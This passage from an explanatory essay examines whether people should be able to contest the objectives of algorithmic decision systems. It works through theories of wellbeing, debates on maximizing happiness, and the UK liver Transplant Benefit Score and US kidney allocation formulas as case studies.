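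This test is more demanding of complainants than Tajouri and colleagues' test, which depends on whether the person actually finds the reasons acceptable. Binns gives the example of a tenant-scoring system. Landlords used to favour members of one religion, and the designers remove that bias from the data. A member of that religion now finds it harder to rent a home but has no good complaint, because religion was never an acceptable reason for the advantage.

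Binns considers the objection that democratic laws already constrain these systems. He replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that operators who have to defend a system must spell out its goal and its limits. A participant in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, said that people cannot contest a system unless they know its purpose. The study adds that people without an individual remedy may still be able to contest a whole system together if they can see that the policy behind it is unfair.

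The test works well against some objectives. A hospital could hardly tell Black patients that it would treat them as healthier because it had spent less on them in the past. The test is much less decisive about C's weights. The council could defend equal weights by saying that everyone's gains matter equally, C could defend higher weights for people who are worse off, and reasonable people could accept either principle. Public reason can therefore rule out an objective without determining which of the remaining ones is best.

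Another difficulty is the number of choices to justify. *Lecture I* (2024), on the power of algorithms over social life, points out that designers have far more decisions to make than traditional authorities do. A social media company decides which posts to allow, how to rank them, and how visible to make each one. Nobody could justify every such choice in a way that everyone would accept, but operators could still be expected to defend the choices that most affect who gains and who loses.

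The political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that such a consensus is possible. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises her view that every consensus excludes someone and that power shapes all social arrangements. On this view, whoever decides which objections are "reasonable" has already taken a side. Mouffe wants opponents to treat each other as legitimate adversaries and to keep arguing. Her criticism weakens Binns's account of how a dispute could end, but it strengthens the case for keeping objectives open to dispute, since no justification would satisfy everyone.

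### Disagreement about wellbeing

When the objective is a measure of human benefit, people may disagree about what benefit is. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of wellbeing. Hedonists say wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say it consists of several goods, such as knowledge, love and friendship, which may benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, describes life satisfaction as a possible fourth theory, on which wellbeing is a person's own judgment of how their life is going overall.

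Imagine that the council can fund one of three programmes for 100 adults who have little money and read poorly.

| Programme | Extra pleasant hours per person per week | People who would choose it | People who learn to read well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch club | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| Cash grant | 2 | 65 | 5 |
| Reading course | −1 | 15 | 60 |

A hedonist would fund the lunch club, and a desire theorist the cash grant. Someone who puts knowledge high on the list of objective goods would fund the reading course, even though the homework makes the average participant's week slightly less pleasant. They can make these different choices while agreeing on every number in the table. The lunch club might also produce friendships, so an objective-list theorist would have to weigh friendship against knowledge before ranking the programmes.

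Measures of wellbeing can also give conflicting results in real data. Research cited by the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that people's life satisfaction drops after a moderate disability but almost fully recovers within two years. A system that maximized life satisfaction would therefore assign little lasting benefit to preventing such disabilities. Yet many people who had adapted to a disability might still strongly prefer not to have it, and an objective-list theorist could count the lost mobility as a lifelong harm.

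An argument for contestation follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what wellbeing is.
2. Their views can rank the same policies differently.
3. A system that maximizes wellbeing has to use one ranking.
4. A public body should not impose a ranking on people who reasonably reject it without letting them challenge it.
5. So people should be able to challenge the measure of wellbeing that a public body uses.

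In *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, the philosopher Gil Hersch argues that the domain of wellbeing is narrower in public policy than in philosophy, which makes agreement more likely. This is a reason to think the problem is smaller than it looks. Relieving severe pain, for example, makes people's lives more pleasant, gives them something they want and leaves them freer to work and see friends. A council can therefore fund a pain clinic without settling what wellbeing is, though it does have to settle that to choose between the lunch club and the reading course.

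The argument also relies heavily on its fourth premise, which would be rejected by anyone who thinks officials should just use the best theory of wellbeing. That premise needs support from an argument like Pettit's or Binns's. Disagreement about wellbeing does show where a right to challenge matters most, because officials cannot defend the disputed choices by saying that every sensible theory gives the same answer.

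### Should governments maximize happiness?

*Political economy of happiness* (2013) quotes the British economist Richard Layard's 2005 call for a revolution in government: "Happiness should become the goal of policy." Layard later developed the idea with Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark and Christian Krekel. They proposed judging a new regulation by adding up its effects on the happiness of everyone in the population.

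In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, Frey and Stutzer (2008) oppose maximizing a national happiness index, although they are prominent happiness researchers. They argue that politicians have other aims, that an index invites manipulation once it decides policy, and that maximizing it bypasses citizens. They conclude that governments should instead treat happiness research as information for public debate.

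They set out their claim about politicians as a formula. Politicians choose policies to maximize

*G*(*H*, *P*, *I*), subject to *V* ≥ *V*′.

- *G* is how well politicians achieve their own goals.
- *H* is the happiness of the population, or at least of voters, as the politicians see it.
- *P* is the private benefit of holding power.
- *I* is their party's ideological goals.
- *V* is the number of votes they expect, and *V*′ is the number they need for re-election.

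Politicians can pursue their own mix of goals when re-election is safe, and they pursue votes when it is in doubt. Neither strategy maximizes happiness except under very restrictive conditions. This is a good reason to scrutinize politicians, but it applies equally to a government that promises to maximize income or health instead.

The claim about manipulation concerns the index itself more. Frey and Stutzer note that governments have redefined unemployment to exclude the long-term unemployed from the figures. Several European countries, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to meet the debt and deficit limits for joining the euro. Governments compile or define these figures themselves, and an independent statistical office would find it easier to protect a happiness survey than figures of this kind. Pettit includes the statistician among the officials who should work independently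 of politicians.

Protecting the respondents' answers would be harder. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, notes that people lose little by misreporting their happiness, and that he knows of no way to measure it that gives them an incentive to answer truthfully. One person in a national survey has almost no influence on policy and therefore little reason to lie. An applicant to the council's programme has much more reason to lie. If the council adopted the weights that C wants, B could claim a starting score of 3 instead of 7. As long as the predicted rise stayed the same, B's weight would increase from 0.6 to 1.4 and B's total from 3.6 to 8.4, enough to beat C's 6.0. The same lie would gain B nothing under the council's original rule, which counts only the predicted rise. C's proposal may be fairer, but it would also be easier to cheat.

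Many people adapt to misfortune, some more easily than others. Frey and Stutzer also point out that maximizing happiness cannot settle whether policy should treat these people differently. Maximizing total happiness might mean awarding less money to an accident victim who is good at adapting, and taxing easy-going people more because they will mind less. Citizens have to decide in some other way whether to accept those results, because that decision is about what the calculation is for.

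Frey and Stutzer argue that maximizing happiness bypasses citizens by reducing them to "metric stations", which report how they feel but have no say in what happens. Stutzer adds that if officials only have to rank projects by their effect on an index, political debate about which problems matter can seem unnecessary.

He cites a field experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken in 49 Indonesian villages. Olken randomly assigned villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. The two methods led to similar projects, but villagers who had voted were much more satisfied with the choice, expected to benefit more and were more likely to think it fair. The random assignment makes this good evidence that people value taking part. It is weaker evidence for a right to dispute objectives, because the villagers voted on projects and did not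 challenge a formula. The result could even encourage officials to hold consultations that please people but change nothing.

Defenders of wellbeing measures can point out that the alternative, national income, reflects little about friendship or autonomy and values public services by what they cost, regardless of the good they do. It also gives more influence to people with more money, since their spending affects prices more, while a happiness index can count everyone equally. Surveys can reveal harms that have no market price, such as aircraft noise and air pollution. With wellbeing as a common unit, officials can compare how much different projects achieve for each euro.

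A formula's explicit weights also make trade-offs visible and easier to criticize. C knows how large a gain the council gave up to secure a larger one for B. A caseworker who chose B after an interview might have made the same trade-off without anyone, including the caseworker, being able to state it.

Frey and Stutzer accept most of this. They even think a national happiness index would be useful, because politicians would have to justify their policies by something broader than income. Their argument is strong against making an index the permanent and only goal of government. It is weaker against a single programme that uses a wellbeing measure, as long as elected representatives chose the measure, independent staff collect the data and people can challenge the choice.

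### People's own standards of wellbeing

The philosophers Dan Haybron and Valerie Tiberius assume that governments may sometimes promote wellbeing, but argue that respect for persons forbids them to rely on any one theory of it, including the theory that wellbeing is whatever people want. They think a government should instead promote what the people it is trying to help see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle. They distinguish these "personal welfare values" from mere preferences, since someone may want a distant forest to survive without thinking that its survival would make their own life go better.

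This is an attractive answer to disagreement about wellbeing, because a participant who values learning would no longer lose out just because an official valued pleasure. It would also turn some disputes about the objective into disputes about facts. If the council recorded each person's values, a participant could appeal by arguing that it had recorded theirs wrongly.

The council would still need to compare gains of different kinds. Suppose that half of the 100 adults care most about pleasure and the other half about learning, and that each programme works equally well for both halves. The lunch club would give the first half a total of 300 extra pleasant hours a week, and the reading course would teach 30 of the second half to read well. The council could respect each person's standards and still not know which gain is larger. Respecting those standards also doesn't help C, who may share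 B's view of what makes a life go well and still think that the worse-off person should come first. Haybron and Tiberius's proposal could reduce disputes about what to measure, but disputes about weights would remain.

### Capture by organised groups

Letting people dispute an objective may mostly benefit those who are good at disputing. Pettit takes this problem from the economist Mancur Olson. When a policy helps many people a little and hurts a few a lot, the few have more reason to organise and can do so more easily. If the council proposed new weights that moved ten places away from one group of families and slightly improved the chances of 2,000 other people, it would probably hear mainly from the ten families. Even when nobody organises, some people complain more readily than others, as in Amsterdam.

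Pettit's remedy is the deliberative opinion poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced. The organisers select perhaps 300 people at random, give them information and time for discussion, and then ask for their opinions. If a tenth of the population had very low life satisfaction, about 30 of the participants should too, whether or not they belonged to any organisation. This works less well for small minorities, since a group making up 1% of the population would have about three members among the 300. Somebody also has to decide which question to ask, and organised groups can try to influence that decision.

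The objection is a strong argument against letting whoever turns up decide. It is a much weaker reason to stop people disputing the objective, because well-organised groups can still lobby officials in private, while someone like C may have no other way to reach them.

### Predictable rules

People plan around rules. Each of the council's three applicants would win under some objective, so if the council kept changing its objective, the month people applied could matter more than their circumstances. A sudden change can also disrupt plans, as in the A-level dispute, when the late switch to new grades left universities with many more students than they had planned for.

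Scheduling reviews would remove much of the uncertainty. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Pettit's ideas to AI and recommends petitions to amend rules, periodic reviews of recurring issues, and public statements about how appeals have changed policy. The council might review its weights every three years and apply any change only to later applicants, so everyone would know which formula applied to them.

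However, C might wait three years for a review and would not get the place even if the council accepted C's argument. That may be tolerable for a support programme that takes new applicants every year, but not for a system that is doing serious harm. Few people would have told the hospitals to wait for the next scheduled review before reconsidering cost as a measure of illness. A schedule therefore needs an exception for serious harm or important new evidence, and the organisation that runs the system should not be the only judge of what qualifies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly holds that an AI provider should not have discretion over which complaints a reviewer can hear.

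With these arrangements, the objection still counts against continuous revision, but not against regular review. The objection is also stronger the more people rely on a rule. Students choose subjects years before they apply to university, whereas most applicants to the council's programme will have done little to prepare for its formula.

### Expertise

Some trade-offs are hard to judge without special knowledge. Stutzer's example is the stigma of unemployment. Reducing it might make unemployed people happier, but stigma may push people to look for work, which helps keep generous benefits affordable. Someone who gave more weight to the happiness of the unemployed without considering this effect might harm them.

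The usual reply separates questions of fact from questions of value. Economists can estimate how long C's gain would last, but they cannot determine from their training how much it should count against B's. The council could ask experts to predict the effects of each set of weights and let elected representatives or a random sample of residents choose the weights.

The separation is useful but incomplete. The hospital researchers' count of chronic conditions, for instance, was a technical choice that also weighed one illness against another. Experts may also disagree about the facts. Stutzer describes two studies of a 1972 reform that added a year of compulsory schooling in the United Kingdom. One found that the extra year raised life satisfaction, while the other found a decrease. A council that relied on only one study would need someone to point out the other, so people should be able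 to challenge even the factual side of an objective.

Pettit supports contestation, but he wants expert bodies, rather than politicians, to make some decisions. He suggests, for example, that a commission of experts and members of the public could set guidelines for criminal sentences, because politicians are tempted to exploit anger about a single terrible crime. Parliament would give the commission its brief and keep ultimate control. People could then argue that the commission had departed from its brief, or that parliament should change the brief.

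*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) is about who should choose the values of AI systems. It explains that someone who opposes expert rule because of coercion has to show that a system's rules can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that democratic control would justify it, and that expert control could not prevent the wrong. A parking fine clearly coerces drivers, but refusing C a place on a voluntary programme may not coerce C. C has a stronger argument that the case for expertise, though convincing about predictions and side effects, does not extend to the weights, because experts have no special knowledge of how much a point at the bottom of the scale is worth.

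### A mandate from an elected body

Finally, the council might reply to C that elected councillors adopted the formula. If every losing applicant could reopen the matter, a few determined people could undo what a majority had decided. Judges take this concern seriously and generally avoid replacing an elected body's choice with their own.

Pettit answers that winning an election does not show that public reasons support each of a government's policies. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) also rejects the common definition of democracy as the selection of rulers by competitive elections. He defines it by the goal of empowering ordinary people, which elections may only partly serve. But his own theory limits this reply, since he accepts a vote among representatives as one way to settle disagreements about weights.

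Whether disputing the objective means asking an elected body to reverse its decision depends on what that body decided. Suppose the councillors voted to "do the most good with the money", and an analyst then chose WELLBYs as the unit and gave everyone a weight of 1. The councillors may never have thought about the weights, so C would not be asking them to reverse a decision. In the A-level case, by contrast, the minister had set the disputed aim deliberately, so its critics had to challenge the minister.

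This suggests that staff could replace a proxy when data show it fails to track what the council wants, as cost failed to track illness, but only the councillors could change an aim or weight they had deliberately chosen. If they had already debated C's weights and given reasons for rejecting them, C would have had the hearing Pettit's argument requires, and would need new evidence or a new council to get another.

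## How have patients challenged formulas that maximize life-years?

The invented council gives its one place to the applicant who would gain the most WELLBYs. Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has allocated many donated livers by a similar rule that counts days of life instead of points of satisfaction. British patients can contest some individual decisions through an appeals panel, and they were asked about the rule itself in a 2025 review. In the United States, patients and doctors argued over a life-years formula for allocating kidneys before it came into force.

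### The Transplant Benefit Score

Before 2018, livers in the UK went to transplant centres according to where the donor was. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that each centre then ranked its own patients by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, replaced this arrangement for many livers with the National Liver Offering Scheme, which ranks patients from all seven centres on one list. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant says it expects the change to increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

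The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, which make up about half of the supply. When a donor died because their heart stopped, doctors at the nearest centre still choose the patient. Children, people whose liver has suddenly failed and people who need several organs are on separate lists with higher priority. Most other adults are ranked by their Transplant Benefit Score.

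The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* A computer turns these into two predictions and subtracts one from the other:

score = *D*₁ − *D*₀

- *D*₁ is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next five years with this particular liver.
- *D*₀ is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the same five years without a transplant.

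The highest possible score is 1,826, the number of days in five years. A patient's score depends partly on the donor, so it changes from one liver to the next. Time already spent waiting does not raise it. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, though the patient's doctors can turn it down.

The exception is a group of conditions called variant syndromes, such as liver disease that causes unbearable itching. These patients may live for years without a transplant, so a score that counts only survival would usually put them near the bottom. The scheme sends a random tenth of the livers that reach this stage to a separate list, which ranks variant patients mainly by how long they have waited. The one-tenth share is also a weight, although it isn't part of the score.

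### Need, utility and benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant considered three goals when it designed the scheme, and the British Liver Trust explained them to patients before the 2025 review. A scheme based on need gives each liver to the sickest patient. One based on utility gives it to the patient who will live longest with it, and one based on benefit gives it to the patient whose life the transplant will extend the most. Three hypothetical patients show how these goals can conflict.

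| Patient | Expected years alive in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Y | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Z | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

X gets the liver if need comes first, Y if utility does, and Z if the goal is benefit.

Putting need first is easy to understand, and most national schemes do it. Doctors can also predict fairly well who will die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards, and some people will think that a poor use of a scarce organ. Aiming for utility gets the most life out of each liver, but more of the sickest patients die, and doctors must predict survival after surgery, which they find difficult. Benefit is a compromise between need and utility. It can still pass over the sickest patient, as it does X, and the British Liver Trust calls it the hardest goal to check. One reason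 is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a transplant.

The choice of benefit goes back to a working group that began in November 2013. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that the group was told to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A simulation compared need, utility and benefit with the existing arrangement. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit model reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life-years across the population. The group recommended the benefit model in November 2014.

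The simulation was a good way to find which rule best met the standard, but the standard came from the group's instructions. When survival is counted from the day a patient joins the list, every death on the list counts against a scheme. Counting only the years after surgery would have made utility look better. Both standards ignore whether a patient can sleep or work while waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant discussed the principles with patient groups at annual meetings, but the goal was already settled for a patient who joined the list in 2018.

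### How a five-year limit hides benefit to the young

The Transplant Benefit Score does not count anything that happens after five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, argues that this limit makes the score underestimate the benefit to younger people, and attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts that often develops in people in their thirties and forties.

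Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3 years without a transplant and 33 years with one, while a 62-year-old would live for 1 year without a transplant and 13 years with one.

| Patient | Gain counted over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 30 |
| Aged 62 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 12 |

With a five-year limit, the 62-year-old scores twice as much as the 30-year-old, even though the 30-year-old would gain 18 more years over a lifetime. The 62-year-old would still rank first with a ten-year limit. The two patients would score the same with a 15-year limit, and the 30-year-old would rank first only with a longer one.

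These figures assume perfect predictions, so better data alone would not help the 30-year-old, whose complaint is about the time horizon. But data still limit the available remedies. A scheme that began in 2018 has not yet followed any of its own patients for 15 years, and a 15-year prediction must assume that treatments in the 2030s will resemble today's.

### What the score does to patients of different ages

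The joint statement quotes *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined these patients' data with representative synthetic data, modelled the score's survival predictions, and compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

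The two groups were equally ill. Both had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the British index of liver disease severity. Two other indices, from Europe and the United States, also showed no difference by age, but the Transplant Benefit Score did.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
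| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The United States and Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, did not prioritize patients by age.

The predictions with a transplant differ by only 26 days, while those without one differ by 598. Most transplant recipients survive most of the next five years, so the five-year limit leaves little room for their predicted survival to differ. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how long each patient is predicted to live without a transplant. The score's designers meant it to balance need and utility, but in practice it comes close to measuring need alone, and by that measure older patients have much greater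 need.

The accuracy of that finding is a separate, factual question. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in waiting-list data may distort the predictions. One likely source of bias is that doctors do not choose transplant recipients at random, and no one can observe how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. If older patients with a UKELD of 56 do die three times as fast as younger ones, the age gap follows from the scheme's goal; otherwise, the model is wrong and the scheme is failing to meet that goal. The study cannot show which is true, because it modelled predictions for patients at one unit and did not compare them with what would have happened.

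The scheme's defenders also have a point about age. After the scheme began, liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups. Younger patients lost priority, but older patients had been more likely to die waiting under the previous system.

### Deaths on the waiting list

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* compares the scheme with the years before it. Among adults who joined the list between 2014 and 2017, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since the scheme began, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The share who died or became too ill within two years of joining was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after it began.

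So the best years under the scheme were clearly better than the years before it, but the worst were no better. The seven patient organisations accept that the scheme has reduced deaths among people waiting. The early results support that view, but the results for the whole period support it less strongly. The comparison also has no control group. The pandemic interrupted the scheme for more than three months in 2020, and the number and quality of donated livers change from year to year. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly, so there is no sign that the new ranking made operations less successful.

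Specialists have revised the formula several times without changing its goal. They updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in the committee that monitors the scheme, they set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero. They also changed how the scheme treats people with liver cancer, whom it had unintentionally disadvantaged. In September 2019, updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared as candidates for an offer. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later, and patients waiting at home could hardly have noticed it.

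### Appeals about individual patients

Since 2011, a National Appeals Panel has considered patients who need a liver but do not meet the criteria for joining the waiting list. The patient's transplant centre submits the appeal. The UK's six other centres each have one vote, and the appeal succeeds if four vote in favour. The panel normally answers within five working days for non-urgent patients, but the centres must reply within 12 hours for the most urgent. A centre can appeal again only if it has new information.

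Between 2011 and 2020, the panel received 149 appeals, 139 for adults and ten for children. It approved 128 and declined 19, and the centres that sent the other two withdrew them. The panel approved 52 of 56 super-urgent appeals, which were for adults who could die within days, and 66 of 83 other adult appeals. Twelve of the 19 refusals involved cancer, usually because it was advanced or had returned.

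Of the 118 adults whom the panel approved, 95 had a transplant. Among these, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. These are excellent results for patients who did not meet the standard criteria, but centres put forward patients they expected to do well. The survival figures also leave out the 23 approved patients who had no transplant, ten of whom became too ill for one and two of whom died waiting. The results show that exceptions can work, but not that the criteria are too strict for everyone else.

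A successful appeal only puts a patient on the waiting list. The ordinary allocation rules then apply, so a non-urgent patient with chronic liver disease gets the same Transplant Benefit Score as anyone else with the same test results. A super-urgent patient goes ahead of others because everyone in that category does.

The panel can also approve a patient for the list because they have a very poor quality of life despite all available treatment and would probably improve with a new liver. Quality of life has no effect on the score, even for patients who joined the list because their lives had become unbearable.

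NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), the listing policy in force since March 2026, keeps a route for exceptional cases. The panel for these cases heard about 15 appeals a year, while more than a thousand people joined the list. Until the 2025 review, patients already on the list had no equivalent way to query their place in the ranking.

### The 2025 review

The review reopened the choice that the working group had made in 2014. The British Liver Trust invited patients, transplant recipients, and their families to complete a survey about both the scheme's overall goals and how well it was working. The final decision belonged to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers.

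The seven patient organisations published their joint statement on 14 April 2025, and 103 patients and members of the public signed it within a week. They wanted the scheme to:

- include quality of life in decisions about who gets a liver
- look again at how the score treats age
- give more weight to life-years beyond the five-year limit
- submit the calculation to peer review and explain it publicly.

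The request about the calculation is for an explanation, since patients could not tell how much weight each fact about them carried. An explanation would help them find mistakes but would not change the ranking. Meeting the requests about the time limit and quality of life would change the objective. The request about age may or may not require changing the objective, depending on whether the model's predictions for older patients are right.

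The statement includes accounts by people who had waited for a transplant. One, who was 39 at the time of the transplant, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. Another, who was 27, had considered suicide. A third, aged 46, waited two years on the variant list with an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. These accounts cannot show how common such suffering is, but they describe a harm that a count of deaths would miss, because all of these patients survived.

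Adding quality of life would require someone to decide how much it should count against survival. Suppose a patient with severe itching can expect to live 4.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a gain of only 0.2 years. If a year with the itch counts as half a year of good health, as in a QALY calculation, the 4.5 years count as 2.25 and the gain becomes 2.45 years. The patient would move a long way up the list, entirely because of the weight chosen for the itch. The patient organisations acknowledge that it is hard to measure quality of life fairly across different liver diseases. Patients would also have a reason to exaggerate their symptoms, just as B would have a reason to understate life satisfaction under the weights that C wants.

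### What the review recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations at two webinars on 23 September 2025, one for charities and patient groups and the other for patients, their families, donors' families and the public. *NLOS* (2025), an invitation from the charity PSC Support, said people could comment on how satisfied they were with the recommendations. The committee had already written them by then, so the survey earlier in the year was probably the better opportunity to influence the goal.

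PSC Support answered the draft six days later. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the committee recommended a score that puts need first and includes quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD, and that no longer uses age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with cancer and variant syndromes would join a single system, with extra points for certain diagnoses. The committee also wanted a simpler calculation, a tool people could use to work out a patient's priority, and a process for appealing a patient's priority on the list.

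This recommendation to change the objective went further than the patient organisations had asked. They had wanted the scheme to count more of the benefit to younger people, but the committee proposed to stop ranking by benefit. A need-based score would probably still help many younger patients, since the younger and older patients in Edinburgh had the same median UKELD. It could also hurt some of them, because a person with PSC may have intolerable symptoms without very abnormal blood tests, and would get low priority from an index built to predict death. PSC Support therefore backed the change only if the score took these other burdens into account. The committee agreed that risk of death was an incomplete measure of need, but also that nobody had a properly validated tool for measuring quality of life in this setting.

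The proposed appeals process would fill the gap between the two existing channels.

| | National Appeals Panel | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the complaint? | A transplant centre, for one patient | Patients, families, charities and clinicians |
| What is the question? | Should this patient join the list? | What should the scheme aim at, and how should it rank people? |
| Who decides? | The other transplant centres | NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers |
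| How long does it take? | Hours or days | More than a year, before any implementation |
| What does success change? | One patient's eligibility | The rule for everyone on the list |

A patient whose disease is worse than the score implies could appeal their priority. What else an appeal could address would depend on the grounds it allows. If the rules award extra points for severe symptoms, a patient can dispute how severe their symptoms are, much as a hardship exception would let C appeal on the facts. Someone who thinks the rules award too few points for those symptoms would still need a separate review.

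Implementation has been slow. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that the organisation's statisticians were still studying the likely effects of the recommendations. Soon afterwards, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation, which will replace the formula. Mumford heads NHS Blood and Transplant's statistical work on transplantation. Rowe is a liver specialist and published critic of the formula who co-wrote the 2024 study of age and the score.

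The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still described benefit as the goal, and in July 2026 *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way the scheme ranks non-urgent patients. PSC Support complained that even some smaller adjustments that specialists had already agreed remained undone after more than five years, and asked for computer systems that could handle changes quickly. Until the new scheme is in place, the charity wants centres to keep choosing recipients for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. The formula does not apply to these livers, and some doctors have used them to help PSC patients whom the national score disadvantages.

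### American kidneys and life years from transplant

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating organs. Its kidney committee began a major review in the early 2000s, when a patient's priority depended largely on waiting time. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how patients, doctors and officials argued over the new rules.

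The committee's early proposal was to rank patients by life years from transplant, or LYFT. Like the British score, it subtracted expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one. Unlike the British score, it had no five-year limit, and it counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant:

LYFT = (*T* + 0.8*F*) − 0.8*W*

- *T* is the expected number of years with a working transplant.
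- *F* is the expected number of years on dialysis after the transplant fails.
- *W* is the expected number of years on dialysis if the patient never has a transplant.

Suppose a 30-year-old can expect 18 years with a working kidney and then 10 on dialysis after a transplant, or 18 years on dialysis without one. This patient's LYFT is 18 + 8 − 14.4 = 11.6. Suppose a 62-year-old can expect nine years with the kidney and then one on dialysis, or five years on dialysis without a transplant. This patient's LYFT is 9 + 0.8 − 4 = 5.8. The younger patient scores twice as high, the reverse of the liver example.

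The committee presented the idea at a public forum in Dallas in February 2007. According to Robinson, one speaker, Clive Grawe, a middle-aged man with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the formula would push people like him down the list because of their age. In September 2008 the OPTN published a request for information on a formula that combined LYFT, time on dialysis, and extra points for patients whose antibodies make them hard to match. LYFT counted most for the best kidneys, and time on dialysis counted most for the lowest-quality ones.

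Older patients and their advocates thought the formula was unfair. It also put people with diabetes at a disadvantage, because they tend not to live as long after a transplant. Doctors doubted that the predictions were accurate enough for choosing between two individuals, and many people found the calculation too complicated to explain to a patient. Supporters could reply that, despite these problems, the formula added years of life, some of which would be lost under a simpler rule.

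The committee dropped LYFT and in 2011 suggested offering most kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal civil rights officials warned that this could break the law against age discrimination, so the committee abandoned that idea too. The OPTN's board approved a different system in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014.

The new system uses four facts to estimate how long each patient will live after a transplant: age, time on dialysis, whether the patient has diabetes, and whether they have had a transplant before. The 20% of patients expected to live longest get priority for the 20% of kidneys expected to last longest. Waiting time is still the main consideration for most other kidneys, with more points for hard-to-match patients. The OPTN also began to count waiting time from the start of dialysis for patients who joined the list after starting it. This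 helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them, a group in which Black patients were overrepresented.

In the British terms, the committee replaced benefit with a limited use of utility. Its simulations projected a gain of roughly 8,000 life-years from each year's transplants, well below the projections for a system built around LYFT. In effect, the participants in the dispute gave up expected years of life for a rule that was easier to understand and more favorable to older patients. It is hard to say how much of this the patients achieved, because surgeons raised some of the same objections and lawyers could make a threat that no patient could. But the patients had an advantage over those in Britain because they could object before the formula governed anyone's care.

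The liver and kidney disputes also show why the time horizon cannot be a purely technical choice. Younger British patients objected that five years was too short, while older American patients objected to a formula that counted whole lifetimes. Better predictions would not have satisfied both groups.

### Asking 431 people to choose weights

The OPTN later began work on another kidney formula, using an approach it calls continuous distribution. It wanted to replace the system's categories with a single score for each patient. The score would add up points for factors such as waiting time, expected survival, difficulty of matching and distance from the donor. In 2022 the OPTN invited anyone interested to join an exercise on how many points each factor should be worth, and 431 people took part.

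The exercise asked people to compare the attributes in pairs and say which was more important and by how much. The analytic hierarchy process then turns the answers into weights. If a participant thinks waiting time is twice as important as expected survival and four times as important as distance, and expected survival is twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57 points out of 100 for waiting time, 29 for expected survival and 14 for distance. Averaging across participants gives the group's weights.

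This exercise put C's question directly to the public, which is rare. It could show whether patients and surgeons disagreed about what matters, and by how much. But the participants were volunteers, so their average could not represent the views of everyone who might need a kidney. The results were also only advisory, because the kidney committee would propose the weights and the OPTN's board would vote on them.

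The ranking depends on the weights and on how quickly patients earn points for each attribute, which the committee also has to decide. Suppose waiting time is worth up to 57 points. If patients earn all of them after five years, someone who has waited five years gets 57. If it takes 15 years, the same person gets 19, although the weight is the same. A participant who gave waiting time a high weight might be dismayed by the result. Participants also couldn't use the comparisons to add an attribute that the organisers had left off the list.

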